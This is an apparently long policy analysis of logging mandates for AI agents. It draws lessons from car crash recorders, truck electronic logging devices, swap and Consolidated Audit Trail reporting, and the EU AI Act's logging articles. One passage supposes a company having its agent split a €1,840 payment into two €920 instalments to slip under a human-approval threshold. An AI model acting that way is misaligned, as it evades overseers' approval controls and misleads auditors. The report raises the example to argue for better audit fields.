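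This last duty matters because crash data are of little use in a dispute with a manufacturer if only the manufacturer can decode them. In 2010, before the duty took effect, US authorities were investigating reports that Toyotas accelerated on their own, and Toyota said at first that only one machine in the country could read its recorders. Once NHTSA had its own readers, it examined recorders from 58 crashes in which drivers had reported sudden acceleration. More than half showed no braking.

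Carmakers kept their recorders even though they could have escaped the "if fitted" rule by removing them. NHTSA proposed compulsory recorders in 2012 and withdrew the proposal in 2019, because by then almost every new light vehicle had one that complied with Part 563. Airbag units already contained the necessary sensors and memory, and the data could help a carmaker defend itself in court. Developers of AI agents also already keep logs, which they use for debugging, but it is less certain that legal defence would give them a reason to keep recording. A company that expects its logs to be used against it may prefer to log less, and changing a software setting is easier than redesigning an airbag unit.

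Revising the standard has been slow. In December 2015 Congress told NHTSA to determine how long recorders should record. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the period from 5 seconds before a crash to 20, and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. Three petitioners, including the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, then asked for reconsideration, according to NHTSA's proposal to amend the rule. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the start until September 2028. According to *USA*, a summary by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, the rule then applies to 25% of vehicles in the first production year, 50% in the second and 75% in the third. All vehicles without special exemptions must comply from September 2031, almost 16 years after Congress acted. Software changes faster than cars do, but a legislator who writes the details of a format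 into law should expect amendments to take years.

The EU has required recorders in newly approved car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, and drivers cannot switch them off. But the recorders may not store anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner, and national authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. Under a 2015 US law, the data belong to the vehicle's owner, but a court can order their disclosure. The EU therefore has a stronger duty to record than the US, but its records are harder to link to a particular person. Anonymous records suit research into why cars crash, but they would be of little help to the glove manufacturer, which needs to know exactly who paid whom.

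### Recording whether the human or the machine was driving

Older recorders cannot show whether the driver or the automated system was in control of a car that drives itself for part of a journey. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a separate data storage system for automated driving. The storage system makes a time-stamped entry each time the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe failure, and each time the driver overrides it. It does not keep video or a continuous record of what the car's sensors detected.

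This short list of events was chosen to answer one legal question, and it is the closest transport precedent for a field that records human approval of an agent's action. An entry showing that the car asked the driver to take over at 14:03:10 does not establish whether the driver could reasonably have done so in the time available, and agent records would have the same limit.

The US has relied more on reports to the regulator. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains why these reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies learn more than others about what happened to their vehicles. Above all, the reports do not include how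 far each company's vehicles drove. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a better record than one with 10 crashes in 1 million, but looks worse if only crashes are counted. Regulators who collected only reports of failed agent actions would have the same problem, because they would not know how many actions succeeded.

### The truck logging mandate

US rules limit most truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day, followed by 10 hours off. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, in logs so easy to falsify that people in the industry called them "comic books". Since 18 December 2017, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has required almost all of these drivers to use an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The device records driving time automatically when the truck moves. It cannot detect whether a driver in a parked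 truck is asleep or waiting to unload, so the driver still enters that information by hand.

Of the three US mandates, the one for trucks specifies the most. Every device must produce the same file, with the same fields in the same order, and send it to an inspector on request. That amounts to level 4 with a right of access. The requirements are stricter than in aviation because a roadside inspector has minutes for each truck and sees devices from hundreds of manufacturers, whereas an accident investigator can spend weeks decoding one aircraft's recorder.

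In 2015 the Department of Transportation predicted that the federal mandate for truck monitoring devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the mandate had made roads safer. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

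Many large trucking companies had installed logging devices years before the mandate, so it hardly affected them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a control group and compared their change in crashes with the change among smaller companies. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the mandate's effect with changes in the economy and the weather. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between their changes is the effect of the mandate. The researchers also separated the period of light enforcement, up to 31 March 2018, from the strict enforcement that followed.

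Drivers followed the hours rules more closely after the mandate. Before it, 6% of inspections found a violation. That share fell to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement, according to Supply Chain Dive. For companies with a single truck, the reduction was 43%, according to the published study.

The three researchers broke down their findings by company size in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article for the trade magazine MHL News. Its unadjusted crash and driving figures compare roughly the first eight months of 2017 with the same months of 2018.

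| Size of company | Inspections with an intentional hours violation | Unsafe driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | 10.6%, then 8.0%, then 6.0% | Up 43.4% (from 248 to 356) | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Fell | Up 18.6% | Rose similarly |
| Large | Already very low | Up 6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

Lockridge (2022) reports in *ELD Mandate* that crashes rose 9% for companies with two to 20 trucks. Raw increases like this one are not estimates of the mandate's effect. In the published study, the estimated increase in unsafe driving by single-truck companies is 26%, well below the raw 43.4%. Scott and colleagues conclude only that crashes at small companies did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have risen.

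They explain the pattern with the criminological idea of offence displacement: people who can no longer break one rule undetected may break another. Most of these drivers are paid by the load or the mile. With paper logs, a driver who lost three hours at a warehouse could make up the time by driving late and falsifying the log. The device removed that option, which left driving faster. Balthrop described to Lockridge the incentive to speed when the dashboard shows 20 minutes left in the working day.

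So the mandate in effect tightened the hours rules without changing their text, because the old records had left room to bend them. FMCSA made several of the rules more flexible in 2020. A law requiring exact records of AI agents' actions could similarly tighten any internal spending limit or approval rule that staff now routinely bend.

### How far the truck evidence goes

The finding that crashes did not fall is weak evidence against the mandate. Police recorded roughly 400,000 crashes a year involving large trucks at the time, so the predicted reduction of 1,844 was less than half a percent. A study that covered about eight months of the mandate would have had great difficulty detecting such a small improvement. The room for improvement was also limited. A large government study found driver fatigue in 13% of truck crashes, a figure that *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork,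 Fatigue and Sleep Health* describes as too low because fatigue is hard to establish after a crash. According to the National Academies, the drivers of other vehicles cause more than half of the multi-vehicle crashes involving tractor-trailers.

Some critics said the researchers should count only crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop replied that such crashes are hard to measure and that driving violations are a less noisy indicator than crashes of any kind. If he is right, the increase in unsafe driving is the study's most informative result.

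Other replies addressed the study's first version, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019). An industry analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and found a dramatic fall in speeding violations across the industry. He credited systems that report a truck's speed to the office, which companies often buy with a logging device. His comparison doesn't directly contradict the study, because it covers companies of all sizes and its "before" period includes more than three months in which the mandate already applied. Owner-drivers with a single truck also have no office monitoring their speed. Both accounts could be true if large fleets slowed down while owner-drivers sped up.

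The owner-drivers' association, which had fought the mandate, welcomed the finding on crashes. It also warned that safety campaigners might use the finding on speeding to argue for compulsory speed limiters, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*.

Evidence from before the mandate was more favourable. At 11 medium and large companies that had adopted the devices voluntarily, trucks with a device had an 11.7% lower crash rate than trucks without one, after adjustment for the year, the company and other safety equipment. Companies that choose to buy the devices may also be the ones that use the data to manage their drivers, so the result may not apply to a company that buys the cheapest device only to comply. Later research on road deaths, which also used a comparison group, found no reduction after the mandate and a possible increase. Overdrive's *ELDs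 and highway safety* (2022) reports more injuries and deaths in truck crashes in 2018–2021 than in the four years before, but its totals have no comparison group and include the pandemic, so they are weak evidence of the mandate's effect.

### Devices certified by their own makers

All of this research assumes that the devices record hours accurately, but many did not. Under the original scheme, a manufacturer declared that its own product met the technical standard, and FMCSA listed it publicly. FMCSA has since acknowledged that this allowed non-compliant devices onto the list and let manufacturers register revoked devices again, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) reports that the agency had revoked hundreds of devices by December 2025, 62 of them that year.

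On 12 November 2026 FMCSA removed 133 devices from its list of certified devices, its largest removal at one time. It revoked 121, and the providers withdrew the other 12. Lockridge (2026) reports the agency's allegations in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*. The agency alleges that some providers ran a support line that trucking companies could call to erase driving time and insert rest periods while the truck was on the road, and that others uploaded false logs during inspections. It also alleges that some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour.

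The speeds were a side effect of hiding hours. A 520-mile trip takes eight hours at 65 miles an hour. If the log records only four, the driver appears to have plenty of working time left, but the implied speed doubles to 130. Such a log can satisfy every format rule. But because all devices produce the same fields, an inspector's software can divide distance by time for every truck in the country and flag impossible speeds. The common format did not prevent this crude fraud, but it made it easy to find. It helps less when a company invents a second driver and assigns the excess hours to them.

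Revoking a device also burdens honest companies that use it. They have 60 days to replace it, and after that inspectors may take their drivers off the road, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026).

FMCSA tightened its vetting of electronic logging devices (ELDs) in December 2025. According to CDLLife, the new steps include checking an applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and comparing each application with those for revoked products. Lockridge (2025) notes in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* that the agency did not require an independent test. These checks may catch a revoked product that returns under a new name, but they are unlikely to reveal that a provider's support staff will delete driving time on request.

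The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, now wants independent certification of electronic logging devices (ELDs), which Canada already requires. Lockridge (2026), in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, reports that the group's plan has six recommendations, three of which FMCSA could probably carry out without new regulations. The group's members stand to gain from certification, since companies that obey the rules lose business to those that buy extra driving hours from their software providers. According to Trucksafe, FMCSA's agenda for 2026 included changes to the device rules.

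Inspectors can also learn something about a company from its tampering. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of enforcement officials, analysed a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026 together with two years of company records. Lockridge (2026), in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, reports that companies cited for tampering had a crash rate 55.7% higher than other companies. Tired drivers may account for part of this. But inspectors also took more of these companies' vehicles off the road, and falsifying logs does not cause mechanical defects. More likely, companies willing to falsify hours also neglect other duties. If so, tampering is a useful warning sign, even if ending it would not remove the whole difference in crashes.

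### From better records to fewer accidents

A record prevents accidents only if somebody uses it to fix their causes. In the 737 case, one finding led to a repair on thousands of aircraft because they all had the same valve. Many companies likewise run their AI agents on the same model inside the same harness, so an investigator who finds out why one agent paid an invoice twice may be able to prevent the error at all of them. That is a strong reason to want good incident records, but finding such causes depends more on detail from the few cases that go wrong than on a uniform file from every company.

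All commercial vehicles in South Korea carry a digital device that records driving time, rest and risky driving. But *Hierarchical model for taxi crashes considering the intrinsic factors of taxi drivers* reports that the authorities do not use these records to punish anyone. Companies could use the data to train their drivers, but they do little of this.

Data can become less accurate when companies choose which records to submit. FMCSA lets trucking companies dispute crashes that were not their fault, so that those crashes no longer count against them. According to Lockridge's 2022 article, companies with a single truck disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, while those with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291. Scott and Balthrop found that these disputes made large companies look 25% safer relative to independent drivers but did not improve predictions of future crashes. Large companies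 had staff to file the paperwork, and large agent operators would probably benefit in the same way if operators could add favourable explanations to their logs at will.

The truck mandate suggests that when regulators use a record to enforce a rule, compliance with that rule will improve, but people will respond to some of the pressure by changing other behaviour. Suppose a law requires companies to log human approval for every agent payment above €1,000. A company that finds approvals slow could have its agent pay a €1,840 invoice in two instalments of €920, and both entries would comply. An auditor could spot the split only if the required fields also included the invoice number, just as an inspector can spot a false driving time only because the truck's file also contains the distance.

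## What compulsory trade reporting achieved in financial markets

Financial regulators have tried to combine reports from thousands of firms, each of which saw only its own part of a trade. After the 2008 crisis, US firms had to report their swaps before regulators had settled on a format, and for years the reports were of little use. For shares and options, US regulators ordered a central database that tracks each order from firm to firm. The database works, but running it has cost several times what regulators expected.

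### Swap reports in more than 70 formats

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or whether a company defaults. Before 2008 most swaps were private agreements, and when the bank Lehman Brothers failed that year, no regulator could work out who owed what to whom. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required firms to report every swap to a swap data repository, a company that stores the reports. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, was to use the reports to spot positions large enough to endanger the financial system.

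Reporting began around the start of 2013. In March of that year, CFTC commissioner O'Malia told an industry audience that the data were unusable (*CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, 2013). He said that staff could not find the "London Whale" in the files. The "London Whale" was a JPMorgan trader whose huge positions in credit swaps had cost the bank about $6.2 billion in 2012.

According to O'Malia, the CFTC had told firms what information to report but had not specified a data format. Each of the more than 70 reporting dealers used the names and codes from its own internal systems. Suppose two banks each have a $10 million swap with the same insurer. One reports the client as "Acme Life" and the amount as "10000000". The other reports the client as "ACME LIFE INS CO" and the amount as "10", in a column that its staff know is in millions. Both reports are correct, but a program that adds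 them up would show two clients with a total of $10,000,010 instead of one client with $20 million.

The reporting had problems beyond the missing format. The rules required over a thousand fields for each swap, many of which arrived empty, and the CFTC's programs crashed when staff tried to load the data. The London Whale remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because JPMorgan had closed or moved much of the position before reporting began.

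But the problems lasted. More than a year into reporting, the CFTC still could not use the data to measure risk exposures, according to O'Malia, quoted in WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data*. Staff had to open each swap record manually, and the weekly swap report occupied two full-time economists, according to WatersTechnology's *Who Watches*. Much of this evidence comes from O'Malia, who thought the CFTC had rushed its rules, but the agency's later decision to rewrite them supports him.

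Regulators got rough totals fairly soon. O'Malia (2014), in *Swap and Trade Repositories*, showed about $330 trillion of interest rate swaps outstanding in early December 2013, of which $200 trillion had gone through a clearing house. A second table in the same slides gave a total of $660 trillion because it counted each swap twice, once for each party. Finding one firm's share of the market is much harder than adding up the whole, because every report has to identify that firm in the same way.

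The CFTC went straight to level 5 of the five levels of mandate, submission to a regulator. It required a long list of fields but did not fix their meanings (level 3) or specify their encoding (level 4).

### Who, what and which trade

The repair took about ten years and began with identifiers.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity identifier (LEI) | Each party to the trade | 20 characters, the last two of which catch typing errors |
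| Unique product identifier (UPI) | The type of swap | 12 characters |
| Unique transaction identifier (UTI) | The individual trade | Up to 52 characters, starting with the LEI of the firm that created the code |

The LEI became an international standard in 2012. Anyone can look up a code in a free public database and find the firm's legal name, its address and often its parent company. If one bank records a client as "Acme Life" and another as "ACME LIFE INS CO", both names share one code. Companies had little reason to pay for a code that mainly helped regulators, so the EU made it a condition of trading. Under a rule known in the industry as "no LEI, no trade", investment firms there have been barred since 2018 from trading for a company that has no LEI.

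Transaction identifiers pose a different problem. Both parties must report the same code, so someone has to create it and share it. Under the rules, a clearing house creates the code if one is involved, otherwise the trading platform does, and so on down to the two parties themselves. Agents' records would need a similar rule. In the glove purchase, it would be simplest for the buyer's harness to create the code.

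In 2018 international committees of central banks and securities regulators published common definitions and permitted values for the most important fields. The CFTC switched to a revised set of 128 fields in December 2022. Reporting in the EU started in February 2014, and repositories there accepted reports in different file layouts. On 29 April 2024 EU firms moved to a single set of 203 fields in one XML format based on the ISO 20022 standard.

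With a single encoding, a repository's software can immediately reject a report if a required field is missing or a date has the wrong form. It can miss other mistakes, such as a bank reporting an amount of 10 when it means 10 million, because 10 is still a valid number.

EU supervisors can measure some of these mistakes because both sides of a trade usually have to report it. In 2021 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found that close to half of open contracts had no matching report from the other side and about 7% of daily reports arrived late. By then firms had been reporting for seven years and already used LEIs as codes for each party, but this had not been enough to ensure that reports matched and arrived on time.

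Comparing the match rate before and after April 2024 does not isolate the effect of the format. Firms had six months to convert their older contracts, and the fields, identifiers and encoding all changed at once. The new rules also require the two sides to agree on more fields, so a contract that matched in 2023 might now fail even if neither side's records had become worse.

The CFTC could have defined its fields before requiring reports, but the Legal Entity Identifier was only just coming into use in 2012, and waiting several more years would have left regulators with as little information as they had before Lehman failed. A better compromise would have been to start with a few dozen well-defined fields and add others later. Instead, firms built reporting systems around their own codes and then had to rebuild them.

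### From the flash crash to a central database

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of this "flash crash". Twenty days after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, proposed a single audit trail for the whole market.

The SEC already had records in a common format. Since the late 1980s, brokers had answered its requests through "electronic blue sheets". The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that these cover only completed trades. Spoofers place orders to mislead others about demand and cancel them before they go through, so the most important evidence never appears in the blue sheets. Other audit trails did record orders, but each covered only part of the market. To merge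 them, staff had to translate between formats, and some records had no common field to link them.

The SEC adopted Rule 613 in July 2012, requiring the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), they submitted a first plan in 2014, replaced it in 2015 and won approval in November 2016. In January 2017 they chose a technology company, Thesys, to build and run the system, and in February 2019 they selected FINRA to take over. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020. In July 2024, 12 years after the rule was adopted, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was complete.

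### How the CAT follows an order

The CAT doesn't require every firm to use the same order number. For example, an investor might ask broker A to buy 1,000 shares, and broker A might send the order to an exchange through broker B.

| Who reports | Event | Code on arrival | Code assigned or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives the customer's order | Customer code | A-17 |
| Broker A | Sends the order to broker B | A-17 | R-204 |
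| Broker B | Accepts the order | R-204 | B-88 |
| Broker B | Sends the order to the exchange | B-88 | X-51 |
| Exchange | Carries out the trade | X-51 | Trade number |

Both brokers' reports contain R-204, and the reports from broker B and the exchange contain X-51. The central database links the reports through these shared codes, then gives the whole chain a single identifier. The plan's term for this is a "daisy chain". If broker B mistypes R-204, the chain breaks, and the operator asks for a correction.

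Firms report each day's events by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and learn of errors by noon. They have until the third day to send corrections, and regulators receive the corrected and linked data on the sixth day. The data were accurate enough for FINRA to retire its older order audit trail in September 2021. FINRA had set a maximum error rate of 5% before correction and 2% afterwards.

The shared codes are needed to link these events and establish which led to which, because time stamps alone are not precise enough. Most firms must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, so two compliant clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds, and many orders can change hands in that interval. Agents' tool calls are usually seconds apart, so looser clocks could suffice for their logs, but each clock's operator would still have to check it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control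 of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC's latest proposal would require firms to verify their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and to keep the results for three years.

Rule 613 let the exchanges and FINRA choose the input format, provided that regulators received uniform data. The operator therefore accepts several formats and uses computing power to convert them. In its concept release, the SEC acknowledged that this causes problems when its staff process and interpret the data. It asked whether all firms should report in an existing industry standard such as FIX, the message format many of them already use to send each other orders. The experience suggests that a central body can manage without a common input format if the fields and linking codes have fixed meanings, though it will keep paying to convert the data.

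### What regulators have used it for

SEC staff found from CAT data that the number of accounts trading shares of the retailer GameStop rose from fewer than 10,000 a day at the start of January 2021 to almost 900,000 on 27 January. In December 2022 the SEC charged two men with making $47 million by trading ahead of a large investor's orders, a scheme that staff had detected with the help of the CAT. Cases like this do not show how many schemes regulators would have missed with the older audit trails, but those trails made patterns spread over several brokers hard to see.

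The SEC also uses the data to prepare new rules. SIFMA, the main trade association of US broker-dealers, objects to this use in *Government in the Dark*. CAT data are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the SEC's calculations.

The CAT introduced order records and central linking together, so its results do not show how much central collection contributed by itself. Regulators could have required brokers to record orders in a common format and hand them over on request, as they do with the blue sheets. An investigator could then have followed a known order from one broker to the next. But searching for suspicious patterns among traders nobody yet suspects requires data from the whole market in one place.

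### Ten times the expected volume

Corso (2025), in *11th Circ. Overturns Funding Model For SEC Database*, puts the CAT's price at $500 million. It has also been expensive to run. The SEC's figures allow a rough comparison between the 2016 forecast and actual costs.

| Measure | Forecast in 2016 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Operating cost a year | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025 |
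| Cost per million events | $3.82 | $1.61 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, is only approximate because it combines a budget with the previous year's volume. Even so, the operator appears to have spent less per event than planned, and the overrun appears to have come from higher volume. Much of the growth was in options, where automated trading firms constantly update the prices at which they are willing to trade. Across the market, these quotes rose from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

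The operator's budget leaves out what brokers spend preparing their own reports. CEI's *The CAT’s nine lives could be up*, an article from a free-market think tank, cites agency estimates of $2.4 billion to launch the system and $1.7 billion a year for reporting.

The SEC began to cut costs in December 2024, with cheaper treatment of options quotes. On 30 September 2025 it allowed the operator to link orders more slowly, do less work on late records and scale back a search tool. On 27 March 2026 it approved a spending cap and let the operator delete options quotes after six months and everything else after three years. The 2026 budget is $156 million, 37% below the initial 2025 budget but almost three times the original forecast.

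These savings make investigations harder. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so the operator may delete the evidence while a case is still possible. Privacy objections also led the SEC to remove names and addresses, so staff who find a suspicious pattern under a customer code must now ask the broker who the customer is. The code works less well for foreign customers, because someone with identity documents from several countries can end up with several codes.

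The most important lesson of the CAT for agent logs is probably about which events must be reported. Autonomous software can multiply the number of events without anyone deciding that the extra records are useful. A harness that checks a payment's status every second produces 3,600 entries an hour, and perhaps only one of them, the change from unknown to confirmed, matters to an auditor. If a law required every tool call to be reported to a regulator, the cost would depend on how many calls future agents make, which legislators cannot predict. A duty to report only actions with outside effects, such as payments, would be easier to budget for.

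### Who pays and who decides

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT, and each has one vote. In October 2025 FINRA complained that four groups of related exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. Broker-dealers pay part of the bill but are represented only on an advisory committee. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the law does not allow outsiders to vote on the governing bodies of plans like the CAT.

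In 2023 the SEC approved a funding scheme that let the exchanges and FINRA pass their entire share of the CAT's costs on to broker-dealers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued. On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, ruled for them. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* explains that the scheme contradicted the SEC's earlier funding principles and that the court wanted a new economic analysis. The judges left the CAT intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). They also suspended their ruling for 60 days, during which the CAT's operator kept sending invoices, as it announced in *CAT Alert 2025 03* (2025). Afterwards it drew on its reserves.

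The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026. For each trade, the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee. Exchanges may not add a new fee that passes their third directly to brokers, and the brokers' obligation to pay ends in March 2028. Citadel Securities and the association went back to court within days, and SIFMA asked to support them in a *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

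On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which requires the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges, FINRA and brokers would instead send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it designates, and Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. Comments are open until 25 January 2027. In August, SEC Chair Atkins had told CAT's operator that a transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

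Funding the CAT through Congress has unusually broad support. According to Legis1, FINRA, Citadel, SIFMA and the exchange groups Nasdaq and Cboe all favoured it. SIFMA has argued that the SEC would weigh the CAT's costs more carefully if they came out of its own budget. Healthy Markets, an investors' association that regards the CAT as an essential tool of government, had also asked for public funding. The American Securities Association, one of the CAT's fiercest critics, welcomed the proposal while calling the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*.

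Public funding would change who controls the spending more than who ultimately pays. By law, the SEC recovers its congressional appropriation through fees on the exchanges, which pass them on to brokers, who pass them on to customers. An annual budget would give the SEC a reason to question each category of data, but it would also make the audit trail vulnerable to a Congress that wanted to save money or weaken enforcement.

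A law on agent logs can avoid most of this dispute by leaving the records with the companies that create them. Each company then pays for its own storage and has a reason to log less, perhaps too little unless the law sets a minimum. But a regulator would need a reason to request the records, and it would have none if the manufacturer never noticed the missing €1,840.

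## What AI laws already require to be logged

The EU AI Act has the most developed logging requirement that any large jurisdiction has written specifically for AI. The companies that make and use AI systems keep the logs, and authorities have to ask to see them. But the requirement starts only in December 2027, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and would not cover the agent that paid for the gloves twice. US state laws require reports rather than logs from the companies that build the largest models.

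### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 sets out what a high-risk system must be able to record. Article 19 sets how long the provider must keep those logs, and Article 26(6) does the same for the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* opens by requiring that high-risk systems be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. A system that relies on users to type up a record at the end of the day would fail this requirement, but one that automatically writes a vague line per task might pass if this were the only requirement.

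The second paragraph also requires the system to record events relevant to three purposes. An agent that screens job applications, which is a high-risk system, illustrates these purposes.

- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it. The log might need to show a sudden fall in the share of women the agent shortlists.
- Helping the provider with post-market monitoring, its duty to keep checking how the system performs after sale. The provider might want to know how often recruiters overrule the agent.
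- Helping the deployer monitor the system in use. The employer might need to see which applications the agent could not read.

These are purposes, and the provider chooses which events to log. Two providers of recruitment agents could choose different events and both comply. The text doesn't even mention the model version, although an investigator could hardly detect a substantial modification without it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines a substantial modification narrowly, as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that planned from the start to replace the model every few months may therefore never make a substantial modification by doing so.

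Only the third paragraph names specific items, and it covers a single use, remote biometric identification. An example is a police camera system that compares passing faces with a watchlist. Its log must contain at least:

- the start and end, with date and time, of each period of use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
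- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item exists because Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This item is the Act's closest equivalent to a compulsory field for human approval. Legislators could write this list because they knew in advance that a court would ask whom the police were looking for and who confirmed the match.

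Even here, the Act names the fields without defining them. If the police update a watchlist every morning, an entry that reads "city watchlist" identifies the database but does not show whose faces were in it that day. The Act also does not list input that produced no match among the required fields. An auditor can use such a log to study false alarms, but not to measure how often the system missed someone on the watchlist.

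Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law requires. Both articles cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", which matters for agents because their records are spread over several companies. If a recruitment firm builds an agent on another company's model, the firm must keep the log from its harness, but Article 19 does not stop the model company from deleting its own copy after 30 days.

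A six-month retention period would be long enough for an accountant who finds an error at the end of the quarter, but it may be too short for a job applicant who learns eight months after being rejected that the employer used an agent.

Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 21 gives authorities access to logs under the provider's control after a reasoned request. Like flight recorder rules, the law allows private encodings as long as someone can explain them. But flight recorder rules also list the parameters to record, and Article 12 has no such list for most systems.

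### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it became law three days later.

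The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the logging duty to the readiness of technical standards. Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead, so the duty will begin even if the standards meant to explain it are late again.

Systems already on the market also get a grace period under Article 111(2), which the Omnibus clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system that reached the market before the new date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could thus run for some time without any duty to log under the Act. How long depends on what counts as a significant change, which is harder to determine for software that its provider updates every week than for a medical scanner.

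### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends, as with any AI system, on what its provider intends it to do. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary. A system can also be high-risk under Annex I if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

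The glove manufacturer could give its agent any of these tasks:

| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buys gloves and pays the invoice | No | Purchasing is not on the list |
| Ranks applicants for a warehouse job | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Assigns shifts according to workers' past behaviour | Yes | So is allocating work on the basis of personal behaviour |
| Decides whether a private customer may pay later | Yes | The list includes the creditworthiness of natural persons |
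| Runs the same check on a hospital company | No | A company is not a natural person |

Neither the agent's autonomy nor the amount of money it controls affects whether the logging duty applies. The purchasing agent would not be covered even with a spending limit of €2 million, because the law bases the duty on possible harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a duplicate payment between companies seldom causes. The manufacturer may find EU rules against money laundering more useful, since they already require its bank to keep transaction records for five years.

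Article 6(3) exempts systems in a listed field if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only converts CVs to a common layout would probably qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so an agent that scores the same CVs could not use it.

General-purpose agents fit this scheme badly. Suppose the manufacturer bought its agent as an office assistant for purchasing, and a personnel manager tells it to shortlist applicants for the warehouse. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The manufacturer would then have to ensure that software it didn't write can produce the logs that Article 12 requires. It is unclear whether one typed instruction is enough to trigger this. If it is, a company could take on these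 obligations without its legal department noticing, and it might have no suitable logs from before the change.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can underlie agents, to track, document and report serious incidents. These reports can give a useful account of what went wrong, but the article does not require a record of each action an agent takes.

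### What the draft standards say about fields

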